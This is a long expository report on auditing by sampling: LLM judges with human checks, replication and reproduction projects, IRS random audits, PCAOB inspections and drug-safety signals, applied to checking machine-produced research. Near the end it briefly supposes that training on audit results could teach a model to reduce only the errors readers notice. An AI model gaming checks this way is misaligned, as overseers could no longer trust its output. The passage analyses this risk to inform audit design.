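The correction removes the filter's bias however bad the filter is, but a bad filter doesn't make the estimate more precise. If eight of the ten errors are on the filter's list, people and the filter disagree about five results: three false alarms and two errors the filter missed. The margin of error is then about a quarter smaller than without the filter. With five more false alarms, there would be as many disagreements as errors, and the filter would give no benefit. So when only 5% of results are wrong, a filter that is right 95% of the time can be useless for estimating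 the error rate.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for using the method. People must read a random sample from the same batch, and the filter must not have been trained on the same human judgments, because it would then look more accurate than it is. Skipping hard results can bias the method's estimate, just as it can bias an estimate from human readings alone.

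*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) adds uneven selection by making the chance that a person judges an item proportional to the machine's uncertainty about it. It applies the Horvitz–Thompson weights to the differences between human and machine judgments. In experiments on survey, census and protein data, the method could save over 80% of the human judgments that classical methods needed.

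A machine that is confident but wrong can badly distort the estimate. If a result has a one in 1,000 chance of selection, and a reader draws it and finds an error the machine missed, that one error adds about 1,000 to the estimated total. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates very noisy, and mixes in some uniform sampling to limit this noise. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses the data to learn a smoother selection rule that keeps the variance low.

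### How much human work selection saves

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured the savings on datasets with known answers, by revealing only the answers to items picked under a selection rule. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an AI judge agrees with people about which of two chatbot answers is better. They used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site that collects such preferences, and had three cheaper language models judge every one.

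Their method audits at random until it has at least 30 human judgments. It then learns which kinds of items have hard-to-predict human answers and audits those more often, while every item keeps a minimum chance of an audit. As in an election audit, people can check the estimate after each judgment and stop when it is precise enough. To get a range ten percentage points wide, the method needed about 870 human judgments, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. Across all the experiments, the reduction was roughly 10% to 25%.

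Most of the benefit may come from how the method combines the judgments. In a simulation, Gao and colleagues compared selection rules using the same calculation for each, and their rule needed only 10.4% fewer human judgments than random selection. Choosing items the AI judges were unsure about did about as well as random selection, and choosing items they disagreed about did markedly worse. This counts against sending people whatever the AI reviewers disagree about. AI judges can disagree about an item that people find easy, or all make the same mistake.

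These savings may not apply to rare errors. Gao and colleagues estimated rates between 52% and 62% from real data. At rates that high, a range ten points wide is informative, but it is of little use if about 5% of results are wrong.

The other study, by Choi and colleagues, took 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence in each. They then simulated 5,000 audits at each of several budgets. Several of the models they examined were badly overconfident, but this doesn't bias the estimate, because they used confidence only to group the answers.

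With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when each group's share matched its size. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%, so a plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Matching checks to group size therefore gave the same precision as a random sample with about a fifth fewer checks. Dividing the checks equally was much worse than ignoring confidence, because too many of them went to very small groups.

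Choi and colleagues also considered having a second model judge the answers, with human checks used only to measure that model's error rates. Even under ideal assumptions, only six of 56 pairings of judge and judged model needed fewer human checks than random auditing, and none did on a test with images. One judge was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many human checks as random auditing. When most answers are correct, a judge can look accurate by accepting nearly everything, but its verdicts are then of little use for identifying the wrong answers.

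### Asking people about part of a result

People can also save time by judging only part of each result. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Inexpensive language models rated ten aspects of each paper, such as clarity and originality. The researchers tried to predict the paper's average reviewer score from those ratings and the reviewers' opinions on a few of the aspects.

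Human opinions on three aspects were nearly as useful as opinions on all ten. With one of the language models, combining opinions on three aspects with the AI ratings gave an average prediction error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. The error was 0.481 for all ten human opinions without the AI ratings and about 0.70 for the AI ratings alone.

The selection rule favours aspects where the AI ratings leave much of the human opinion unexplained and the unexplained part affects the score. An AI rater that is always one point too generous needs little human help, since a constant error is easy to subtract. Choosing the aspects where the AI and people seemed most likely to disagree worked much worse. When the rule could choose three aspects, it chose the same three for every paper (claims and evidence, originality, and significance), so a fixed list would have done just as well.

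These results are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the opinions on each aspect from the same reviews whose scores the researchers were predicting. They also measure agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong about the papers.

The rule never selected ethics at the budgets tested. Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it, so asking about it hardly improved the predictions. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which aspects people must always assess, even if those aspects do little to help predict the score. They also recommend full human reviews of a random fraction of papers, because otherwise nobody would check the parts left to the AI, which may repeat the same mistake across many papers.

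## Replication projects as sampled audits of published science

Researchers were checking samples of published papers before AI systems could write papers, and these projects are the closest thing to an audit of a whole scientific literature. A reproduction repeats the original analysis on the original data, which can expose coding mistakes and misreported numbers. In a replication, researchers study the same question with new data, which can also show that a finding was a fluke.

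Large replication projects have covered psychology (2015), experimental economics (2016) and social science experiments published in Nature and Science (2018). In the 2018 project, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments (*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*). The magazine Orbiter reports that 13 of the findings (62%) held up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the well-powered replications in earlier social science projects found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The effects were, on average, about half as large as in the original studies. A 2021 project on preclinical cancer research had similar results.

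### Where the random sample gets lost

Tyner and colleagues ran the replications for SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to test whether people or machines can judge the credibility of research. The organisers drew 3,900 papers from 62 social and behavioural science journals by stratified random sampling, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Each eligible paper needed a team with the right expertise, equipment and interest. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164. Of those, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original.

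The 34 unfinished replications are a small problem. The success rate for the 198 would be 41% if all of them had failed and 58% if all had succeeded. The papers that no team took on matter much more. Counting every eligible paper without a result, the true rate for the 1,500 could in principle be from 5% to 94%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published 95% range of 43.8% to 54.7% accounts only for chance and assumes that the papers teams chose and finished are like the rest.

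One part of that assumption is easy to check. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed replications. Weighting each discipline's result by its share of the eligible papers gives a rate of about 50%, so the imbalance hardly changes the rate. But this weighting cannot correct for differences in how hard studies are to repeat. A quick online experiment is much easier to repeat than a study that took years, and Tyner and colleagues point out that expensive research could plausibly be more replicable, less replicable or about the same.

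Even odds of replicating are therefore a sensible first guess for an unreplicated paper from these journals and years. That guess doesn't apply to null results or qualitative research, which the project left out. The odds also depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues found replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria. The most generous criterion pooled the new data with the original data, which already supported the finding.

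### Why one failure does not refute a study

A replication can miss a real effect by chance. Suppose researchers repeat 100 studies with 545 participants each, the median in SCORE. Suppose also that half of the original claims are false and the rest are true, but with a real correlation of only 0.10, the median in the SCORE replications. About 18 of the true claims and 49 of the false ones would fail to reach statistical significance, so more than a quarter of the failures would concern real effects. The original papers reported a median correlation of 0.25, and a study of this size would almost never miss an effect that large.

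The replication team can also make mistakes, or its study may differ from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why the original effect occurred.

Nor does a successful replication prove the original right, because both studies may share a faulty measure or a flaw in the design.

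### Repeating the original analysis

Reproductions need data but no new participants. SCORE researchers looked for data from 600 papers and found it for 24%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that they tested 143 papers, of which 74% reproduced at least approximately. About 106 of the 600 papers, or 18%, are therefore known to reproduce. Applying the 74% to all 600 would assume that papers with missing data are as sound as the others. Among the tested papers, those that shared both data and code reproduced much more often (91%) than those whose data the researchers had to rebuild from public sources (38%).

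The Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions by volunteer teams, had better results with journals that require authors to share their materials. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles that 12 such journals published in 2022 and 2023. The teams reproduced 85% of the results. When they made other reasonable choices in the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

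Most teams chose their own paper, often from a shortlist of about five. About 45% cited the methods as a reason and about 25% cited the time the work would take, while only 3.6% said they doubted the main results. Because teams chose their papers, the sample isn't random, and the project warns that its rates may be optimistic. More experienced teams found fewer robust results, which suggests that the 72% partly reflects problems that less experienced teams missed.

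The Institute's newest results come from Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*. Teams examined 64 of the 146 eligible articles that the journal published in 2024 and 2025. They could fully reproduce 58% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% when they started from the raw data, partly because many authors had not shared the raw data or the code that cleaned it. Even a careful check that starts from the final dataset would miss an error like the faulty data-cleaning script in the running example.

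About 63% of the articles had at least one coding or reporting error. Most of these had only minor errors, but about a quarter of all the articles had an error that could affect the estimates or their interpretation.

### AI agents that reproduce papers in bulk

AI agents can now do enough of this work that researchers don't have to wait for volunteers to pick papers they like. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) listed all 3,464 quantitative papers that three leading political science journals published from 2010 to 2025, then sampled eight per journal per year, 384 in all. Claude directed the work and interpreted error messages, while conventional programs ran the authors' code and compared its output with the coefficients in the papers' regression tables. A number counted as a match only if it agreed to every decimal place the paper reported.

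The workflow could get the necessary materials for 251 papers, and 237 of those (94%) reproduced fully, which measures how well shared code works. Those 237 are 62% of all 384 papers, which measures how often someone can check a paper drawn from the sample. Xu and Yang avoid the gap in SCORE by counting papers without usable materials as failures, which lets them estimate rates for the whole list. They put full reproducibility at 29.6% before the journals adopted transparency rules and 79.8% afterwards. These rates don't estimate how many papers are right, because a paper can reproduce perfectly and still use the wrong method.

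A larger project, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), collected every available replication package from five leading economics journals, 4,452 in all, instead of taking a sample. Its workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. That total doesn't separate trivial slips from wrong conclusions, and it is too high to help much in choosing what to read. Experts would have to grade random samples of both flagged and unflagged articles to estimate how many have serious errors.

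Schwartz and colleagues also found that removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of 1,908 articles. Such sensitivity may be a better reason to read an article closely, but it still applies to about half of those tested.

AI checkers have reported even worse results in machine learning. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that an American company's agents examined all 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 ICML conference. Only 92 had at least five claims that the agents could check, and the agents reproduced 80% or more of the claims in just eight of those 92. The causes included missing files and outdated software, and four papers relied on AI models that are no longer available. The article also describes a checker based on GPT-5 that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of the AI papers it examined. Flags this common need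 a measure of severity before they can guide readers.

### Predicting which studies will fail

If experts can tell in advance which findings won't replicate, a group could spend its time on those. Researchers have tested this with surveys and prediction markets, in which people trade shares that pay out if a study replicates, so the price serves as a forecast. *Predicting replicability* pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys slightly less often, as Twardy (2021) summarises. The original paper's p-value, a measure of its statistical evidence, also helped predict the outcome.

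In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to choose which experiments to replicate. They had 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments from the journal PNAS, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two drawn at random from the other 17. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but only four of the bottom 12 did, so someone looking for unreliable findings would have found more of them in the bottom group.

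The two random picks gave traders a reason to bet honestly on every study, since any study might be chosen. They also make it possible to estimate a replication rate for all 41 studies. Each pick represents 8.5 studies and neither replicated, so the weighted estimate is 14 in 41, or 34%. If one had replicated, the estimate would have been 55%. The team's figure of 54% is correct for the 26 experiments it repeated, but two results from the middle group are far too few to establish a rate for the whole list.

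SCORE collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the results of 37 replications. Prediction markets had a median accuracy of 73%, and structured group discussions 68%. These figures are uncertain because 27 correct forecasts out of only 37 would fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 86%. Forecasting seems to be harder in a new field. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), experienced forecasters had an average accuracy of only 0.57.

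Machines did worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that none of the three automated systems they built for SCORE could tell replicable claims from the others. The systems used methods such as simulated markets and knowledge graphs, and their designers aimed to predict expert opinion, so the result is weak evidence about what current language models could do, especially if they can run a paper's code.

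Forecasts that are 73% accurate are useful but miss many errors. If half of all findings are unreliable and forecasters recognise reliable and unreliable findings equally well, 73% of the findings they doubt will be unreliable. If only 5% of results are wrong, as in the running example, the same skill would raise the share of errors among the results people read from 5% to about 12%, and more than a quarter of the errors would still be among the results the forecasters trusted. It is unknown whether mathematicians or biologists could judge machine-produced results this well, because the forecasters in these projects judged social science studies done by people.

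### Random audits of new research

Replication projects usually examine papers years after publication. You et al. want journals and conferences to audit a random share of the papers they accept, for instance by rerunning code, checking comparisons with earlier methods or validating a theorem. They argue that even a low audit rate would discourage authors from submitting results that would fail a check. The venue would publish its findings as an addendum to the paper, so that audits correct the record instead of punishing people.

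Those two aims conflict. If a venue audits 2% of papers and its auditors detect 80% of bad results, an author with a bad result has a 1.6% chance of exposure. Exposure would deter an author who cares only about the expected payoff only if its harm to the author were more than 60 times the gain from the bad result. A polite addendum may not do that much harm. Many authors probably fear embarrassment more than this calculation implies, but You and colleagues offer no field data on how authors would respond. Even if it deterred nobody, a random audit would let the venue estimate its error rate.

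The obvious objection is that audits take too much work. In the Institute for Replication's economics and political science project, each team spent an average of 13 days on its paper. At that rate, a venue that audited 5% of 2,000 accepted papers would need 1,300 team-days a year. Agents like those of Xu and Yang could do much of the work when a paper comes with data and code. They can't repeat an experiment on people or animals, so audits that include replications would still take a lot of work, and a venue would be tempted to pick the papers that are easiest to audit.

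Making audits fair is harder. If auditors check only papers that come with data, only authors who share their data risk being audited. Counting missing data as a failure removes the incentive to withhold data but penalises researchers who must protect patients' privacy. A venue could let these researchers give auditors confidential access. Random selection stops anyone from singling out a rival, but an audited author's mistake becomes public while the same mistake in another paper stays hidden. Since most of the audited articles in Psychological Science contained some error, a venue would need to state which errors matter.

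Authors also need a chance to respond, since auditors make mistakes. SCORE invited original authors to review the plans for each replication before it began. Venues would also have to keep permanent copies of the data and code. Some of the Institute's teams in the Psychological Science project found files that seemed to have changed after publication. When that happens, nobody can be sure whether an error was in the original work.

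## Tax and financial audits, where random and risk-based selection can be compared

Tax authorities have far more experience with random audits than scientific journals do. For decades, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited some tax returns because they looked wrong and others at random, and it has let outside researchers study both sets of results.

### How the IRS chooses returns

Nearly all IRS audits are operational audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax. They made up about 98% of audited returns for tax year 2014 (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*). The IRS selects returns using simple rules, examiners' judgment and computed risk scores, but keeps the details confidential. One long-standing score, the Discriminant Function (DIF), estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax on a return significantly. Returns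 with high scores are more likely to be audited.

The other 2% came from the National Research Program. The IRS groups returns by features such as income and tax credits, then draws a random sample from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an operational audit usually covers a few issues. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train DIF. It does not train DIF on operational audits, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. A score trained only on returns picked by an earlier score would be unlikely to find errors in the kinds of return that the earlier score left out.

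The random programme has shrunk as resources have declined. GAO's *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's audit office, gives a sample of 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and about 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of those 4,000 were a random sample of all returns. An AI model helped pick the other 2,500 because their filers seemed likely to owe much more tax. Other things equal, a random sample of 1,500 has a margin of error about three times as wide as one of 13,000. Estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500.

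### Audit rates and what audits find

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to its *Compliance presence*. The table uses IRS figures for individual returns from tax year 2021, the latest year for which the usual time limit on audits has passed.

| Type of return | Share audited | Closed audits that changed nothing | Recommended tax per closed audit |
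|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.3% | 13% | $14,000 |
| Claims the EITC | 0.7% | 19% | $5,500 |
| Income of $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% | 21% | $43,000 |
| Income of $10 million or more | 6.6% | 43% | $175,000 |

Audits of the richest group were the most likely to find nothing, but auditors recommended over 30 times as much tax per audit for that group as for EITC claimants. Audits of the richest also take more staff time, so the table overstates their advantage.

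The low no-change rates for other groups are partly misleading. The IRS conducts about 70% of audits by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. The audit then counts as having found an error, even if the claim was valid and the letter went to an old address. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that GAO has told the IRS to calculate the no-change rate without these default cases.

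Recommended tax also differs from the amount collected. Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*, which attributes most of the drop to staff cuts. The audit and collection staff shrank by about 36% between fiscal 2024 and January 2026.

### Looking for revenue and measuring it at the same time

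To compare selection rules fairly, Henderson and colleagues used returns whose errors were already known from the random programme's audits between 2006 and 2014. Each rule selected 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. It could use audit results only for the returns it had selected, and only after a year's delay. Each rule also had to produce an estimate of the average under-reporting in the whole pool.

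One of the rules, Adaptive Bin Sampling, was their own invention. It uses a model to predict the under-reported tax on each return and groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It then picks a bin at random, favouring bins with high predictions, and picks a return at random from that bin. Since every return has a known chance of selection, Horvitz–Thompson weights give an unbiased estimate.

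| Selection rule | Under-reported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

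Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much money as random selection and had almost no bias, but its estimates varied far more from one trial to another. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with 15% for random selection and 10% for the third rule, which estimates the total from a model instead of weights. So the claim that one rule can do well at both finding money and estimating the total is true only for someone who cares much more about bias than about spread.

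The IRS cares about bias because noise tends to cancel out over several years, while a bias can recur every year. Henderson and colleagues could measure the third rule's bias because they knew the true total, which an agency using the rule would not know. A research group that wants a rough figure for one batch might still prefer the third rule, especially since adding 60 random picks to the highest predictions cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% and reduced revenue by only about 5%.

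These results come from replaying old audits, and the pool contained an unusually large share of high earners. The 53.1% in the table therefore doesn't mean that random audits of the whole public would find errors in nearly half of all returns.

### A score that looks for the wrong errors

Elzayn and colleagues studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014, to see whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and calculated upper and lower limits on the gap. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as other taxpayers to face an audit. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

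Finding this gap took only the full list of audits and an estimate of each taxpayer's race, but explaining it required the random audits. Operational audits show errors only in the returns the IRS chose, so they can't show what a different selection rule would have found. With nearly 72,000 random audits, Elzayn and colleagues could test other selection rules on returns whose errors they already knew.

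The IRS says it designed its main program for auditing EITC claimants to find credits that people weren't entitled to. In the researchers' simulations, a rule designed to do this selected Black claimants more often than others, while a rule designed to find the most unreported tax selected them less often. Many of the biggest errors were in the returns of people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black. A rule based only on credits ranks these returns too low, because much of the missing tax isn't part of the credit.

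A rule based on total unreported tax would find more money, but each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check than a claim about a child. An agency short of staff could drift towards the errors that cost the least to confirm. A research group could do the same if it trained its risk score on crashes and missing citations, which software detects easily, and then assigned its readers to the results with high scores.

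### Random audits that didn't look deeply enough

Even with random selection, the IRS missed much of the tax evasion by the richest Americans. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2025, first released in 2021), Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues examined 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people in most income groups had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, compared with less than 1% for people in the top 0.01%.

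The random audits rarely detected hidden foreign accounts, even when the taxpayer had one. Between 2009 and 2012, a series of enforcement programmes led many people to disclose such accounts, and very high earners were heavily over-represented among them. This counts against the obvious reading of the audit results, that the very rich are unusually honest.

Private businesses were a second gap. In the US, the profits of partnerships and of small companies called S corporations count as their owners' personal income. Examiners auditing an owner usually didn't check whether the business had reported its profits correctly, so up to half the taxable income of the highest earners went without a thorough check. A separate, small programme of random audits found that S corporations failed to report about 20% of their net income.

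Correcting for both gaps raises the estimated total of unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but greatly changes how that income is distributed among taxpayers. The top 1% accounted for 11.4% of unreported income in the uncorrected audits. Their corrected share is between about 20% and 44%, depending on assumptions that can't be settled with the data. A risk score trained on the uncorrected audits would probably greatly underestimate the risk of underreporting by the richest taxpayers. According to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff* (2026), partnership audits fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025.

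The auditors didn't look deeply enough. Guyton and colleagues stress that this was a limitation of the audit procedures of those years, not a necessary flaw of random audits. Specialists might have found much more if they had examined the foreign accounts and businesses of the same randomly chosen people.

The IRS estimates how much its examiners miss from the differences between examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this correction raised its estimate of the tax that individuals under-reported from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, which implies that examiners detected about 52% of it.

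This correction can't reveal a scheme that no examiner recognises. GAO describes a pilot in which ordinary examiners and the agency's specialists in very wealthy taxpayers separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally found different potential problems, so the correction may miss a lot of misreporting on very high-income returns. The estimate can also be too high, because some examiners may report errors that aren't there.

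### How people respond to the prospect of an audit

Audits can improve compliance even among people who aren't audited, if they think they might be. Kleven and colleagues (2011) tested this in a Danish field experiment with audits and threats of audits. Guyton and colleagues cite that experiment and later studies for the finding that people seldom hide income that someone else, such as an employer, reports to the tax authority. For other income, they say, the usual ways to deter evasion are more audits, higher penalties or a stronger sense of duty.

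More frequent audits could also encourage people to hide their evasion better. Guyton and colleagues suggest a model in which a taxpayer can pay a fixed price for a scheme that auditors are unlikely to detect, such as a chain of shell companies. The scheme is worth buying only for someone who has a lot of tax to evade and a substantial risk of an audit. Because audit rates are highest for people with the highest incomes, those the IRS watches most closely have the most reason to buy concealment. The model fits the pattern in their data, but it doesn't show how much of that pattern is due to audit rates.

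An audit also takes up honest people's time and worries them. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that audits that find nothing can make taxpayers less compliant afterwards. These effects are a non-statistical argument against random audits and one reason the IRS has faced pressure to keep its random sample small.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

Financial auditors often combine random and risk-based selection in a single step. Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar in the books the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar. Larger invoices are therefore proportionally more likely to be checked.

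Suppose a company's books list $1.2 million in unpaid customer invoices, and an auditor has time to check 60. She divides $1.2 million by 60 to get an interval of $20,000. She picks a random starting point in the first interval, say dollar 7,000, and checks the invoices that contain dollars 7,000, 27,000, 47,000 and so on. Any invoice for $20,000 or more is certain to be included. One for $2,000 has a 10% chance, and one for $200 has a 1% chance.

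If all 60 invoices are correct, the upper limit on the overstatement is 3/60, or 5%, of the total by the rule of three, which is $60,000. If one invoice listed at $2,000 should have been $1,500, the auditor counts the $500 error as $5,000 because the invoice had a 10% chance of selection.

The method is good at finding assets that a company has overstated, which is usually what an auditor of unpaid invoices worries about, but it often misses amounts that are too low. A $50,000 invoice that someone entered as $50 has only a one in 400 chance of being selected, and an invoice that nobody entered can't be selected.

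A research group could count dependent results instead of dollars. It would then be 40 times as likely to read a lemma that 40 proofs use as one that a single proof uses.

### Inspections of the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the US. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that its inspectors chose 64 of Deloitte's audits in 2025: 48 because they seemed risky, 12 at random, and four because they suited a team studying particular topics. The 64 audits they chose at Ernst & Young (EY) were divided in the same way.

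Inspectors look for audits in which the firm had too little evidence for its opinion of a company's accounts. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, for example, the firm used too small a sample to test part of a company's revenue.

The latest rates in Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) were 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. Their combined rate was 8%, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025.

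None of these is the rate for all of a firm's audits, as the PCAOB warns, because inspectors choose most of the audits in their sample based on risk. From 2023 to 2025, 39 of the 139 EY audits chosen for risk were deficient (28%), compared with four of the other 48 (8%), according to PCAOB (2026) counts. The overall rate of 23% mostly reflects how many risky audits the inspectors chose, and the rate for all of EY's audits in those years was probably closer to 8%.

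Inspectors also read only part of each audit, usually the hardest part. This makes them more likely to find a problem than if they chose pages at random, but they can't find problems in the parts they skip.

A larger random sample could give a fairer estimate of the deficiency rate. At Deloitte and EY, none of the 12 audits picked at random in 2025 was deficient, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. The PCAOB says it uses random selection to be unpredictable, and 12 audits may be enough for that.

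*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the sudden improvement may reflect more lenient inspections after the government replaced most of the board and cut its budget. It puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at about one in 14,000. The post also notes that the board approved the four reports on different dates, which might mean that some firms had persuaded it to remove findings. It acknowledges that this is speculation, and the firms may simply have improved.

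Inspectors chose 48 risky EY audits in each year, so a switch to random selection can't explain the fall from 18 deficient audits to three. But they could have changed what they considered risky or deficient. Even a large random sample wouldn't rule out a change in what counted as deficient, since lenient inspectors would pass randomly chosen audits too. A better test would be to give current inspectors some files from 2023, without the original verdicts, and see whether they find the same problems. A group that tracks the quality of AI results over several years could easily do the same with a few old proofs.

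### How far the comparison with AI output goes

The National Research Program is a good model for a group with thousands of unread results. Such a group could keep a small random sample separate from its risk-based reading, study it more thoroughly than anything else, and use it to estimate the error rate and train the risk score. It would also need to send the hardest results in the sample to specialists, or it might miss errors in them, as the IRS's random audits missed some tax evasion by the very rich.

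A research group has some advantages over a tax authority. Checking a correct proof does no harm, so random reading takes up only the readers' time, and the group can reasonably choose a larger share of its results at random. IRS officials told GAO that they can't validate their correction for missed errors in the field because they can't audit the same taxpayer twice. A research group can give one result to several readers, or plant errors and see who finds them.

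Errors in machine-produced results may also be easier to fix than errors in tax returns, because a research group can correct a faulty script once. Taxpayers share mistakes too, particularly when promoters sell the same tax shelter to many clients, but the IRS has to pursue each taxpayer separately.

The comparison is weakest on deterrence. People who submit AI results may take more care if they expect an audit, but that expectation won't change what the model produces unless its developers use the audit results to train it. Such training could reduce errors in general, or it could reduce only the kinds that readers notice, which would leave the group with a problem much like the one the IRS has with shell companies.

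Tax agencies can measure most errors in dollars, while a research group has no common unit for comparing a false lemma with a wrong dose. Tax agencies also have more time to learn. Some IRS risk scores had not been updated since 2001 when GAO reviewed them, but tax returns change slowly enough that an old score may still be somewhat useful. AI developers release new models every few months, and a score trained on one model's mistakes may predict the next model's mistakes poorly. The group would have to draw a new random sample for each new model before it could trust the score again.

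## Drug-safety surveillance and the flagging of surprising results

Flagging surprising results requires only an expectation to compare each result with, not the record of past mistakes that a risk score requires. These flags expose errors and may also lead readers to the work that matters most. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Shi and Evans in which the improbability of a hypothesis often strongly predicted its scientific impact.

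For more than 20 years, drug regulators have flagged combinations of a drug and a reaction that turn up more often than expected in reports of suspected side effects. Patients, doctors and drug companies send in these reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs one of the largest databases of them, EudraVigilance. The database received 1.77 million reports in 2025, on about 1.1 million patients, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

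### Comparing reports with an expected number

A single report seldom shows whether the drug caused the illness, since people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators therefore sort the reports into a two-by-two table for each drug and reaction. Here is an invented example.

| | Reports of liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 8 | 392 | 400 |
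| All other drugs | 2,500 | 497,500 | 500,000 |

Liver failure appears in 2% of the reports about this drug and in 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio, which is 4. Its 95% range is about 2 to 8.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives the usual conditions for a flag: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The study also requires the bottom of the 95% range to be above 1. The chi-squared statistic measures how poorly chance alone would explain the table. The drug in the example has a chi-squared statistic of about 18 and meets all four conditions.

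The EMA uses a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, according to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*. It divides 8/392 by 2,500/497,500, which gives 4.1. The two ratios are almost the same for rare reactions.

Both ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If chance would produce 0.01 reports of some combination and one arrives, the observed number is 100 times the expected number, but one report is still very little evidence. Bayesian methods therefore shrink the ratio towards 1 when the counts are small. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses reports from around the world for the World Health Organization, uses a measure called the Information Component. To calculate it, the Centre adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number, divides the first result by the second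 and takes the logarithm to base 2.

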